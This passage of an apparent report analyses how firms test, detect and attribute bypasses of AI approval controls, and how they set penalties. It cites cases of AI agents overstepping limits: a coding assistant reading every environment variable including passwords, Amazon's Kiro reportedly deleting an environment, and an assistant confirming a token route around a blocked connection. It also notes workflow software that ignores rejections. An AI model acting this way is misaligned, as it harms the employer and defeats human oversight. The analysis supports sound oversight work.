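Here *p* is the catch rate (0.2), *n* is the number of tests (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 11% to 33%, so the firm can be fairly sure that most requests like these get through. It can't tell whether a new prompt design that raises the score from 10 to 15 out of 50 has helped, because chance alone could produce that change. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take about 250 tests.

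The results are much weaker evidence about individuals. If every developer has a 20% chance of catching each planted request and receives five, about a third of them will catch none (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and ranking them would only reflect chance.

How the firm designs the test affects what it measures:

- **Safety.** As in Anthropic's experiment, the firm should change only the text of the prompt, so that an approval sets nothing off.
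- **Fairness.** The request should break a rule that the approver knows, and the prompt should contain enough information for them to notice.
- **Timing.** The firm should plant requests late in long sessions as well as early. Anthropic's testers would have scored 17% or 5% depending on the timing.
- **Comparison.** Some of the planted requests should look similar but be acceptable, because someone who refuses everything would otherwise score 100%.
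- **Records.** Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted requests, so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

Some approvers who miss a planted request will have read it and misjudged it, so a 20% catch rate doesn't mean that 80% of approvals involved no review. The firm can ask each approver straight afterwards what they approved, and someone who has no idea probably didn't read the request. The rate also applies only to the kind of request the firm planted. If the planted commands are obvious, developers will probably catch fewer of the subtle ones in real work.

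Staff can learn to spot planted requests or warn one another about them, and a manager who wants a good score can choose easy ones. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore write the requests and vary them. The firm benefits if staff read more carefully because any prompt might be a test, but it has to keep testing to find out whether the effect lasts.

### Where unapproved AI use leaves traces

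Seeded tests can't detect an employee who never sends a request through the approval system. To find unapproved AI use, a firm has to search records it keeps for other reasons.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | A work laptop connecting to an AI service | What the employee did there, and often whose account they used |
| Identity records | An employee using their work identity to sign in to an AI tool | Accounts that staff open with a private email address |
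| Expense claims and company card statements | A paid subscription | Free tools, and tools that staff pay for themselves |
| Connected applications | A tool that an employee has allowed to read work email, calendars or files | Text that the employee copies and pastes |

Connected applications are a good place to start looking for bypass, because their access usually continues until someone removes it. An employee may try a meeting-notes tool once and forget about it while it keeps reading their calendar.

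None of these records proves a violation. An employee may have visited an AI company's website to read about its prices, or may have permission to test the tool. The firm has to compare what it finds with its list of approved tools and exceptions, and then ask the employee. That list can be out of date, because suppliers add AI features to software that the firm approved years ago. Network logs may not reveal these features, because work laptops can connect to the same address as before.

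Personal devices are the largest blind spot. If an employee photographs a document with their own phone and sends the picture to a chatbot over a mobile network, none of the four records shows it. Zapier's survey, which Boston 25 News published, doesn't measure how much use goes unrecorded, because its figure of 26% for workers who got around a restriction combines personal devices with personal accounts, and network logs still show a personal account used on a work laptop.

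Closer monitoring of laptops could make this blind spot larger. Some employees want to hide their use of personal AI accounts for work, and they can switch to their phones if they learn that the firm has begun checking network traffic. The logs would then show a fall in unapproved use that had only moved to phones. Few firms could justify monitoring employees' own phones to detect it.

### Estimating the users whom no record shows

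Capture-recapture uses two incomplete lists to estimate how many people are on neither. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a firm's network logs identify 120 people who use unapproved AI tools, and its expense records identify 80. Thirty people are on both lists. The network logs therefore caught 30 of the 80 people in the expense records, or 37.5%. If they caught the same share of all users, the total is 120 ÷ 0.375, or 320. The usual formula is:

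total = people on first list × people on second list / people on both lists

= 120 × 80 / 30 = 320

The two lists together name 170 different people (120 + 80 − 30), so an estimated 150 users are on neither. The estimated total of 320 has a 95% interval of roughly 240 to 390, which accounts only for chance.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Heavy users break this assumption, because they are more likely both to show up in the network logs and to claim a subscription as an expense. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

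Anthropic's experiment shows how large the error can be, because the true total is known. The two lists here are the dangerous commands that testers caught and those that auto mode caught. The testers caught 143, auto mode caught 937, and 137 were on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of 978, including 35 that both missed. The true total was 1,053, including 110 that both missed. The commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch, so the lists weren't independent, and the estimate left out two-thirds of the commands missed by both.

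The estimate can also be too high. If office staff mostly use free tools on the company network while home workers mostly claim for subscriptions, few people will be on both lists. With only 15 people in common instead of 30, the estimate would double from 320 to 640. The auditor may also fail to match "Liz" in the expense system with "Elizabeth" in the network logs. Missing five of the 30 matches would raise the estimate from 320 to 384.

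Heavy use seems the more likely source of error in most firms, so 320 is better read as a minimum once the auditor has checked the matching. The auditor can partly check for this error with a third list, such as connected applications, by seeing whether people on it with an expense claim appear in the network logs more often than those without one.

Even with independent lists, the estimate of 150 leaves out anyone who had no chance of appearing on them, such as an employee who uses a free chatbot on their own phone.

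### Asking about behaviour that people hide

Surveys can reach that employee, but only if the employee answers honestly. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*). We can't tell from a direct question how many others used them without admitting it.

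A list experiment protects people by asking them how many statements in a list are true of them, but not which ones. In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton (2025) used this method to study students. One group saw six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading". The other group saw the same six and a seventh, which said that they had used AI to cheat on an assessment in the past 12 months. Newton also merged the answers 0 and 7 into one option, because an answer of 7 alone would have revealed that the student had cheated.

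The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share who cheated. If the first group averages 2.40 and the second 2.62, the extra 0.22 must come from the seventh statement, so about 22% cheated. Newton's actual estimate was also 22%. He cites a study by Nguyen and Goto in Vietnam, where 9.6% of students admitted to cheating when asked directly, but a list experiment put the share at 23.7%.

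According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), the method assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others, and that people count honestly. A nervous employee who sees a statement about banned AI tools may report a lower number.

It also needs a very large sample, because the harmless statements add random variation. Suppose a firm splits 1,000 employees into two equal groups, and the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1.2. The estimate then has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about three for a direct question to all 1,000. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 25,000 people.

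Randomised response hides each answer with a game of chance. *Do they really wash their hands?* describes a version with a spinner, which *Do they really wash their hands?* illustrates with cheating in exams. For AI at work, the spinner might point to "Have you ever used an unapproved AI tool for work?" 75% of the time and to "Have you never used one?" the other 25%. Only the employee sees which question came up, so a "yes" could mean either thing. The firm can still work out the overall share:

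share who have used one = (share answering "yes" − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25)

If 40% answer "yes", the estimate is 30%. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error is about six percentage points, much smaller than the list experiment's.

The game doesn't always make people honest. If wary employees answer "no" whatever the spinner shows, the share of "yes" answers can fall to 20%, and the formula gives an impossible estimate of −10%. *Controlling social desirability bias* reports that some studies have produced negative estimates, although a meta-analysis found the method more accurate overall than direct questions.

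The strictest test of a survey method compares people's answers with what they did. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, had 6,505 people play online dice games in which the researchers could detect cheating, then asked them whether they had cheated. Two common versions of randomised response produced no less misreporting than a direct question.

A newer version, the crosswise model, doesn't need the spinner. Employees see a sensitive statement next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in January or February", and say only whether their answers to the two are the same. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that people seem more likely to answer at random with this version than with others. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, which can make rare behaviour look common. The model's higher estimates, which researchers often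 treat as a sign of honesty, can therefore come from confusion.

It's simpler to ask people about their colleagues, but their answers may overstate how many bypass the controls. In a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, about 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of other students did, a co-author told Chicago Booth Review (*Why Students Lie About Using AI*). Students may have hidden their own use, but KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* points out that they may also have overestimated everyone else's. At work, ten people could also all be thinking of the same colleague.

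Gaps between worker and firm surveys don't prove that workers are hiding their AI use. Between 35% and 40% of US workers say they use AI at work, while the main survey of US firms put adoption at 5% to 7%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of that gap to how the surveys measure use rather than to workers hiding it.

### Students, but apparently not workers

Researchers have used these methods to study AI cheating by students, but there seems to be no published list experiment or randomised-response survey of unapproved AI use at work. The largest study covered more than 95,000 students at 20 US public universities in 2024. Its lead researcher, Igor Chirikov, told Kapoor of UC Berkeley that it used an indirect method to make honest answers easier. At least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for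 University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025) applied randomised response to 498 students at a European university.

Research on workers has used other methods. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, ran a survey experiment on how a duty to disclose ChatGPT use would affect consulting firms, where some staff conceal their use. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, collected 125 real cases of people secretly using language models.

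Indirect questions more than doubled the rate among students in Vietnam, but that doesn't mean the true rate among workers is twice what Zapier found. Employees have more to lose than most students, and they may trust a survey less if their employer commissioned it. An industry body could run a list experiment across many employers to get a large enough sample and make it harder for any one firm to learn about its own staff.

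The wording would matter as much as the method. Chirikov called his figures conservative partly because students had to recognise that their use of AI wasn't allowed. A statement such as "I broke the AI policy" would likewise miss workers who didn't know they had broken it, while "I put a customer's details into an AI account that my employer doesn't provide" would count them too.

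## Deciding whether a person or a system was responsible

Reconciliation can show that an action had no valid approval, but not who is accountable for it. Suppose the repository server lists another deletion from Ana's account, this time of the branch `release-2.5`, and no approval matches it. An investigator must find out which account was used, who or what controlled it, and who is accountable for the deletion.

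The server's log shows which account acted. It is harder to establish who or what controlled the account, because Ana may have typed the command, her coding agent may have issued it, or a colleague or a thief may have used her login. Deciding who is answerable means judging who had which duties, and the answerable person can be someone who never touched the account, such as the administrator who gave the agent its permissions. Zhao warns that even complete records don't show what an approver understood or intended, or who bears legal responsibility. xAI's public statement about the May change to Grok's prompt didn't establish which account made the change, who or what controlled that account, or who was answerable.

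### Why the account name misleads

When a coding agent uses its user's credentials, the server logs the agent's commands under the user's name. If the server receives 40 commands a day from Ana's account and her agent issues 36 of them, an investigator who picks one at random and assumes Ana typed it will be wrong 90% of the time. The log also doesn't record whether Ana asked the agent to run those 36 commands.

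The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* calls this the default failure. It happens partly because people hand over their passwords and keys. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the US standards agency, NIST, has seen people share too many of their credentials with agents.

A shared account can also block an investigation when two logs disagree. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a mail gateway lists four emails from an agent's account and the agent's own log lists three. The case stays undecided until another record, such as an identifier for the sending program, shows who or what sent the fourth email.

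### Separate identities and delegation tokens

The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and record whom it is working for. NIST began a project on this with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed ways to tell agents from people and link each agent to particular users. In October, NIST published ten principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

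A more detailed design comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, uses OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens. For Ana's agent it would work like this:

1. Ana signs in to an authorisation server, which issues permissions, and approves the agent's request to delete branches in one repository.
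2. The agent proves its own identity to that server with a short-lived credential.
3. The server issues an access token, a digital pass. Its `client_id` field identifies the agent and its `sub` field identifies Ana. Other fields can state which system the token is for, what it permits and when it expires.
4. The repository server checks the token before it deletes anything, and logs both identities.

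The log can then separate cases that look identical when the agent borrows Ana's credentials:

| What happened | Log with borrowed credentials | Log with separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| Ana typed the command | Ana | Ana, from her terminal |
| The agent acted for Ana | Ana | The agent, on behalf of Ana |
| The agent ran on a nightly schedule, for nobody in particular | Ana | The agent, on its own authority |

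Under the draft, clicking "yes" on a permission prompt in the agent's own interface also doesn't count as authorisation until the authorisation server has issued a matching grant. The server might send an approval request to Ana's phone, so that the evidence of her approval would come from a system the agent doesn't control.

These designs are unfinished. An IETF working group adopted the proposal from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft in September 2026. Such drafts create no legal duty. Zhao found that the working group's list of minimum audit fields includes the action requested but omits the values that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

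A token is also limited as evidence. It shows that the agent had permission to act for Ana, but not that she asked for this deletion. Attackers can steal tokens, or forge them if they have the right key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and stole more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

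An agent may also find its user's credentials. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that couldn't find the file it expected, so it read every environment variable on the computer, including passwords. If Ana's agent found and used her password, the server would log the action as Ana's. Separate identities are therefore reliable only if the agent can't reach the person's credentials.

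### An order for the investigation

Once the investigator knows as much as possible about control of the account, five questions help to establish responsibility.

| Question | Evidence that settles it | Who is answerable if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did software fail to enforce the decision? | The recorded decision, the command sent, its effect, and a replay of the case in a test system | Whoever builds or maintains the control |
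| 2. Did the person inherit the setting? | The settings in force at the time, and the history of who changed them | Whoever chose the setting or failed to correct it |
| 3. Did the agent go beyond its instruction? | The full request, the agent's transcript, and the exact command | Whoever gave the agent that much access, and possibly its supplier |
| 4. Did the person choose the bypass? | What the screen showed, whether they knew the rule, and their own explanation | The person, to the extent that they knew and had a choice |
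| 5. Did a manager require it? | Messages, deadlines, targets, and how the manager treated staff who waited | The manager, sometimes together with the person |

Checking the software and settings first protects people from premature accusations, because an investigator can do it without accusing anyone. A fault found there may also change how the other evidence should be read. For example, if the approval prompt never appeared, an employee's failure to refuse it is not evidence of carelessness.

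Finding that configuration allowed an action doesn't end the investigation, because several causes can combine. Suppose Claude Code's record shows that configuration, rather than a person, allowed the deletion of `release-2.5`. The settings history shows that the IT department had allowed all `git` commands two days earlier, and Ana had no standing permission of her own. She had asked the agent to "remove branches nobody uses", but two colleagues were still working on `release-2.5`. The IT department is then responsible for the missing approval prompt, and the agent misjudged which branches were in use. Ana's request was vague, but there is no evidence that she chose to bypass anything.

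The answers would change if Ana's manager had told her to finish the clean-up that day "without waiting for sign-off". The investigator should ask what the manager said even when the person admits the bypass, because someone who fears for their job may not volunteer that they were following orders.

### When software ignores the decision

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that clicking "reject" stops an action. They gave three AI models 100 retail customer-service cases each and ran every case twice, once with approval and once with rejection. They checked the shop's records for changes rather than relying on the models' own reports.

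The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, but left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished. In one case, a model had approval for two actions, completed the first and then asked again about the second. In another, the model may have been right to wait for the customer to confirm a price difference it had found.

Unfinished work can mislead an investigator, although it isn't a bypass. The log contains an approval with no matching action, as if somebody had dropped the task. If an employee then does the work by hand, that action may not match the approval either.

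The software around the models failed more seriously. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals but didn't restart the approved step after certain pauses, so it omitted 336 of 672 approved actions. After the researchers repaired the code that schedules the steps, all 672 went through. In tests of Agno, another framework, a person approved a bank transfer and later withdrew it in favour of a different one. The old transfer still went through in all four tests with each model. This was a bypass because the approval was no longer in force, but the person had done nothing wrong.

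The clearest failures came from n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. Of 59 public workflows that the researchers could compare, 55 stopped after a rejection and four carried on. Three of the four never checked the person's answer. One sent a customer a reply, another queued a video for production and the third published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path set the status to "Approved". All four passed a check that looked only for an approval step.

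The failure rate in the workflow test was 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. The researchers selected workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so this rate doesn't estimate how often workplace software ignores a rejection. They also chose the retail cases for their risk, and the CrewAI figure comes from many repeats of 42 tasks.

Using the study's method, investigators should trace the decision from the approval record to the model's command, the software that ran it, and the effect, in that order, and look for the first mismatch. If the model never issued an approved command, the fault probably lies in the model or the information it received. If the command disappeared or an old one ran, the scheduling software is the likely cause. If the action followed a rejection, the workflow probably never checked the reviewer's answer.

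### When a person and an agent both contribute

Many bypasses will have no single cause. TechRadar also describes an employee who asked an AI assistant for pages from the company's internal documentation. When the assistant's official connection appeared to block them, the employee asked whether a new access token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The story comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, and outsiders can't check it.

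On this account, the employee proposed the route and the assistant helped, so the answer to the fourth question is at least partly yes. Much depends on the wording of the refusal. "Company policy forbids this" would be good evidence of a deliberate bypass, whereas the employee might have read "connection failed" as a fault to work around. The employee may also have taken the assistant's help as a sign that the route was allowed. If the assistant had suggested the token unprompted, the firm would need to fix more in the tool and ask less of the employee.

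The documentation system's log would probably contain little of this, perhaps only that the employee created a token and that someone used it. Zeltser warns in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that such logs record the person's action but not the AI's part in it, so investigators blame the employee for a decision that the AI influenced. Only the conversation could show whether the employee or the AI first thought of the token, so a firm that deletes the conversation should be slow to blame either.

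### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

A public dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, concerned the same questions. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The sources also said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

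Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. It said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

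The two accounts can both be right, because the newspaper was mostly describing what issued the damaging command and Amazon was describing why nothing stopped it. But "user error" is a poor description of misconfigured permissions unless the user configured them. If an administrator had set up the engineer's role too broadly, the misconfiguration was not the engineer's error.

Amazon's comparison with other tools is fair about access, because anyone with those permissions could have deleted the environment. But it doesn't show whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete it. An outsider would need the engineer's instruction to Kiro and the agent's transcript to judge that, and Amazon has published neither.

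It also isn't clear that anyone bypassed a control. If peer review became mandatory only afterwards, the rules in December may have allowed the engineer to proceed alone. The newspaper's sources suggested that a second approval was normal, but it may not have been required.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office provides a strong warning against trusting system records. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches, many of which were run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed money missing, sometimes because of its own errors, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters repay it and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

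The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It said that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data were accurate.

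In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. An entry in a branch's accounts therefore didn't prove that someone in the branch had made it.

Sub-postmasters had little chance of proving this themselves. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred.

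An employer that dismisses Ana because her account appears in a log makes the same inference as the Post Office did from Horizon's records, and she would have even less chance than the subpostmasters of checking the system herself. Horizon did not involve AI or approval controls, though, and few employers prosecute their own staff.

### Safeguards for the person accused

In the Horizon case, the Post Office treated its data as certain. To avoid that mistake, investigators should state how confident they are in each finding and why. They might report that Ana's account certainly deleted the branch, that her agent very probably issued the command (its log has a matching entry), and that nobody knows whether she saw a warning. A single verdict of "90% confident" would hide which findings were weakest. If a necessary record is missing, "undecidable" should be an acceptable result.

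Sub-postmasters couldn't examine the system used to accuse them, so an accused employee should get the relevant logs, the settings history and details of any known software faults. The employer should preserve this evidence as soon as it opens an investigation, because routine deletion could remove records that would clear the employee. The employer may need to hide a customer's details, but it shouldn't rely on evidence that it refuses to show the employee.

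The employee should be able to contest the findings before the employer acts on them. She might know that her agent was running a scheduled job at the time, or that the software had skipped a prompt the week before. The employer should explain the technical evidence in terms she can follow and give her time to get help. The burden of proof should stay with the employer because it controls the records.

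In the Horizon cases, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. In an AI case, the team that runs the approval software has a similar conflict of interest, since it avoids blame if the finding is "user error". Someone outside both that team and the employee's management should review the evidence and have the power to order a replay. A small firm could hire an outside expert for serious cases and use a manager from another department for minor ones.

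### Legal limits on monitoring workers

Investigators need prompts, transcripts and messages, but collecting them can intrude on workers' privacy. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a lawful basis and a specific purpose for monitoring, to collect only the personal data necessary for that purpose, and to tell workers about the monitoring. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. The employer must also complete a written impact assessment before any monitoring that poses a high risk to workers' rights.

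Staff can know about a rule without knowing how they are monitored. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had fired an engineer for using a work messaging account for private conversations. He knew that the company banned personal use. Its managers had read his messages, including some to his brother and his fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. Among other failings, they hadn't established whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

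The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An employer in the EU therefore normally can't dismiss someone just because a detector flagged them. Where the law allows such a decision, the employer usually has to offer human review and a chance to contest it.

National rules also apply. A German works council, which represents employees, has a right of co-determination when an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring staff behaviour. This can include an agent's telemetry, even if the employer wants it only for security. US law is generally looser and varies by state. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain their acknowledgement.

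An employer can reduce the conflict by opening full conversations only to investigate a specific incident. A second person should approve that access, and the system should log it. Without these limits, an investigation into one bypass can become a general search of an employee's work.

### Whether monitoring increases rule-breaking

Monitoring can also affect the behaviour it measures. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks or ignoring instructions. This may be only because employers monitor more closely where people break more rules.

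To test the direction of the effect, the researchers gave about 200 other US employees a set of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and the people who believed they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers' explanation is that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt they were treated fairly.

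The experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey, but cheating on a short task for researchers is very different from skipping a security review at work. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples from earlier research on electronic monitoring at work and found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and harmful behaviour by employees, which suggests that the average effect is small. Monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in that behaviour (0.09 squared). They also found essentially no relationship between monitoring and performance, and slightly more stress among monitored staff.

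Narrower monitoring has reduced misconduct. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants that adopted software to look for signs of theft in sales records. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour, not because restaurants replaced them.

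The restaurant software searched transactions for a specific kind of theft, which is closer to reconciling approvals than to recording everything on an employee's screen. None of these studies examined bypass of AI controls, so it's uncertain how developers would react. The evidence supports checking actions that needed approval more strongly than it supports watching people continuously. There is also some evidence that staff will accept those checks more readily if they think the process is fair.

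## Setting penalties

Staff weigh a penalty by its size and by how likely they are to receive it, so a firm has to set the two together. The economic theory of penalties begins with *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. The expected benefit of an offence is

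*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

*Y* is what the offender gains, *f* is the punishment in money terms, *p* is the chance of conviction, and *U* is how much the offender values a given sum. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters someone who cares only about the average result as much as a certain loss of $100.

### What the chance of a penalty consists of

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm detects 60% of bypasses, attributes half of those to a person, and penalises 30% of the people it identifies. The chance that a bypass leads to a penalty is then

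*p* = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09

If a bypass is worth $100 to an engineer and has a 9% chance of being penalized, the penalty has to exceed $100 ÷ 0.09, or about $1,111, to make waiting for approval the better choice. A smaller penalty would be enough for an engineer who has qualms about the bypass or would bear part of any harm.

| Improvement | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | $1,111 |
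| Detection rises from 60% to 70% | 10.5% | $952 |
| Attribution rises from 50% to 60% | 10.8% | $926 |
| Sanction rises from 30% to 40% | 12% | $833 |
| All three | 16.8% | $595 |

Raising a chance by ten percentage points helps most where the chance is lowest, because it increases a 30% chance by a third but a 60% chance by only a sixth. Here the most effective improvement may also be the easiest, because the firm already knows who was responsible in these cases and only has to stop excusing people because they are valuable or because the launch went well.

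Punishing more people on weak evidence would be unjust and would also undo the gain. If staff who wait for approval run a 2% risk of a mistaken penalty, waiting lowers their risk of a penalty by only seven percentage points instead of nine, and the penalty needed to deter bypass rises from $1,111 to $1,429.

Raising the penalty looks cheaper than raising the chance of being penalized, because better detection needs software and investigators, while a firm can write "dismissal" into its policy for free. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average result, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. He thinks this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture.

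He also notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. Managers can likewise refuse to impose a penalty they think is unfair. Suppose the firm raises its penalty from $1,111 to $5,000, and managers respond by penalising 5% of the people identified instead of 30%. The chance of a penalty falls to 1.5% and the expected penalty falls from $100 to $75, so the harsher rule deters less.

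### Evidence on certainty and severity

Research on crime mostly finds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the punishment does. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US National Institute of Justice, summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and calls this certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later essay *Deterrence* specifies that the deterrent is the certainty of apprehension, rather than the certainty of everything that may follow it.

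Nagin relies on five studies he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, the threat of a short jail term persuaded many people to pay overdue court fines. In California, people who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence were arrested about 20% less often than similar people who didn't, but the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies found no convincing evidence that offending falls when young people reach the age at which adult courts can sentence them.

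Nagin concludes that making penalties more severe has diminishing returns. Introducing a small penalty where there was none can change behaviour a lot, but lengthening an already long prison sentence has little effect. The fines trial also shows that the certainty of a penalty isn't enough on its own to deter people, since they paid the fine to avoid something they disliked.

One reason he gives for the strong deterrent effect of certainty applies directly to offices. Getting caught brings informal penalties, such as embarrassment and lost standing, whatever the formal penalty is. Suppose an engineer would pay $200 to keep colleagues from learning that they had skipped a review. The firm identifies the person behind 30% of bypasses (0.6 × 0.5), so if colleagues always find out, the informal penalty provides $60 of deterrence. The formal penalty then has to supply only the other $40, so it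 can be $444 instead of $1,111. Where everyone skips review and nobody is embarrassed by it, the informal penalty disappears.

Studies of office rules are closer to the subject but provide weaker evidence. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) pooled 25 studies of why employees follow information security policies. On a scale much like a correlation, the effect sizes were 0.54 for employees' personal norms and ethics, 0.41 for certainty of detection, 0.33 for the expectation of punishment and 0.11 for its severity. Severity had almost no effect (0.04) for rules about one specific practice, such as updating anti-virus software, and most approval controls are rules of that kind.

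The gap between certainty and severity may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot's 2019 follow-up, *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, drew on 95 papers and found medium-sized effects for both. Severity also seems to matter more for malicious acts than for ordinary shortcuts. Most of the 25 studies in the earlier analysis asked people whether they intended to comply, and someone who intends to follow a rule may also like to think that rule-breakers get caught, which could make certainty look more effective than it is. The research still gives a company good reason to spend its next dollar on detection rather than harsher punishment, but it doesn't show how many bypasses either would prevent.

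### The inspection game

In Becker's model, the authorities choose the chance of detection once. In practice, an auditor responds to what staff do and stops looking if there is nothing to find. The inspection game models that response.

An employee decides whether to bypass a control, which would gain them *b*. At the same time, the firm decides whether to audit the action, at a cost of *c*. If the employee bypasses the control, an audit always catches the bypass and averts a loss of *L*. The employee then loses *F* on average, counting cases where the firm fails to identify or punish them.

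| | Firm audits | Firm doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Employee waits | Employee 0, firm −*c* | Employee 0, firm 0 |
| Employee bypasses | Employee *b* − *F*, firm −*c* | Employee *b*, firm −*L* |

If *F* is larger than *b* and *L* is larger than *c*, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the firm always audits, staff stop bypassing the controls, and the firm pays for audits that find nothing. If it then stops auditing, staff can bypass without penalty, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other no reason to prefer either choice.

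Let *a* be the share of actions that the firm audits. The employee is indifferent when the gain from bypass equals the expected penalty:

*b* = *aF*, so *a* = *b*/*F*

Let *r* be the share of actions that bypass the control. The firm is indifferent when the cost of an audit equals the loss it can expect to avert:

*c* = *rL*, so *r* = *c*/*L*

The bypass rate doesn't depend on the penalty. With *b* = $100, *F* = $1,000, *c* = $20 and *L* = $400, the firm audits 10% of actions and staff bypass the control in 5% of them. If the firm doubles the penalty to $2,000, it audits 5% of actions and the bypass rate is still 5%. Because the heavier penalty makes auditing seem less necessary, the firm audits less, and staff are as willing to bypass the control as before.

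Cheaper audits reduce bypass. If automatically matching actions to approvals cuts the cost of an audit from $20 to $10, the bypass rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, because audits are then worth running even when violations are rarer.

People don't follow the theory this closely. Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker reported two laboratory experiments with inspection games in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009). Heavier punishment made inspectors inspect less, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced offending, contrary to the theory. So a larger penalty probably does deter some staff. The experiments did support the warning about auditors, so a firm that has just toughened its penalties should check whether its audits have become less frequent.

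### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

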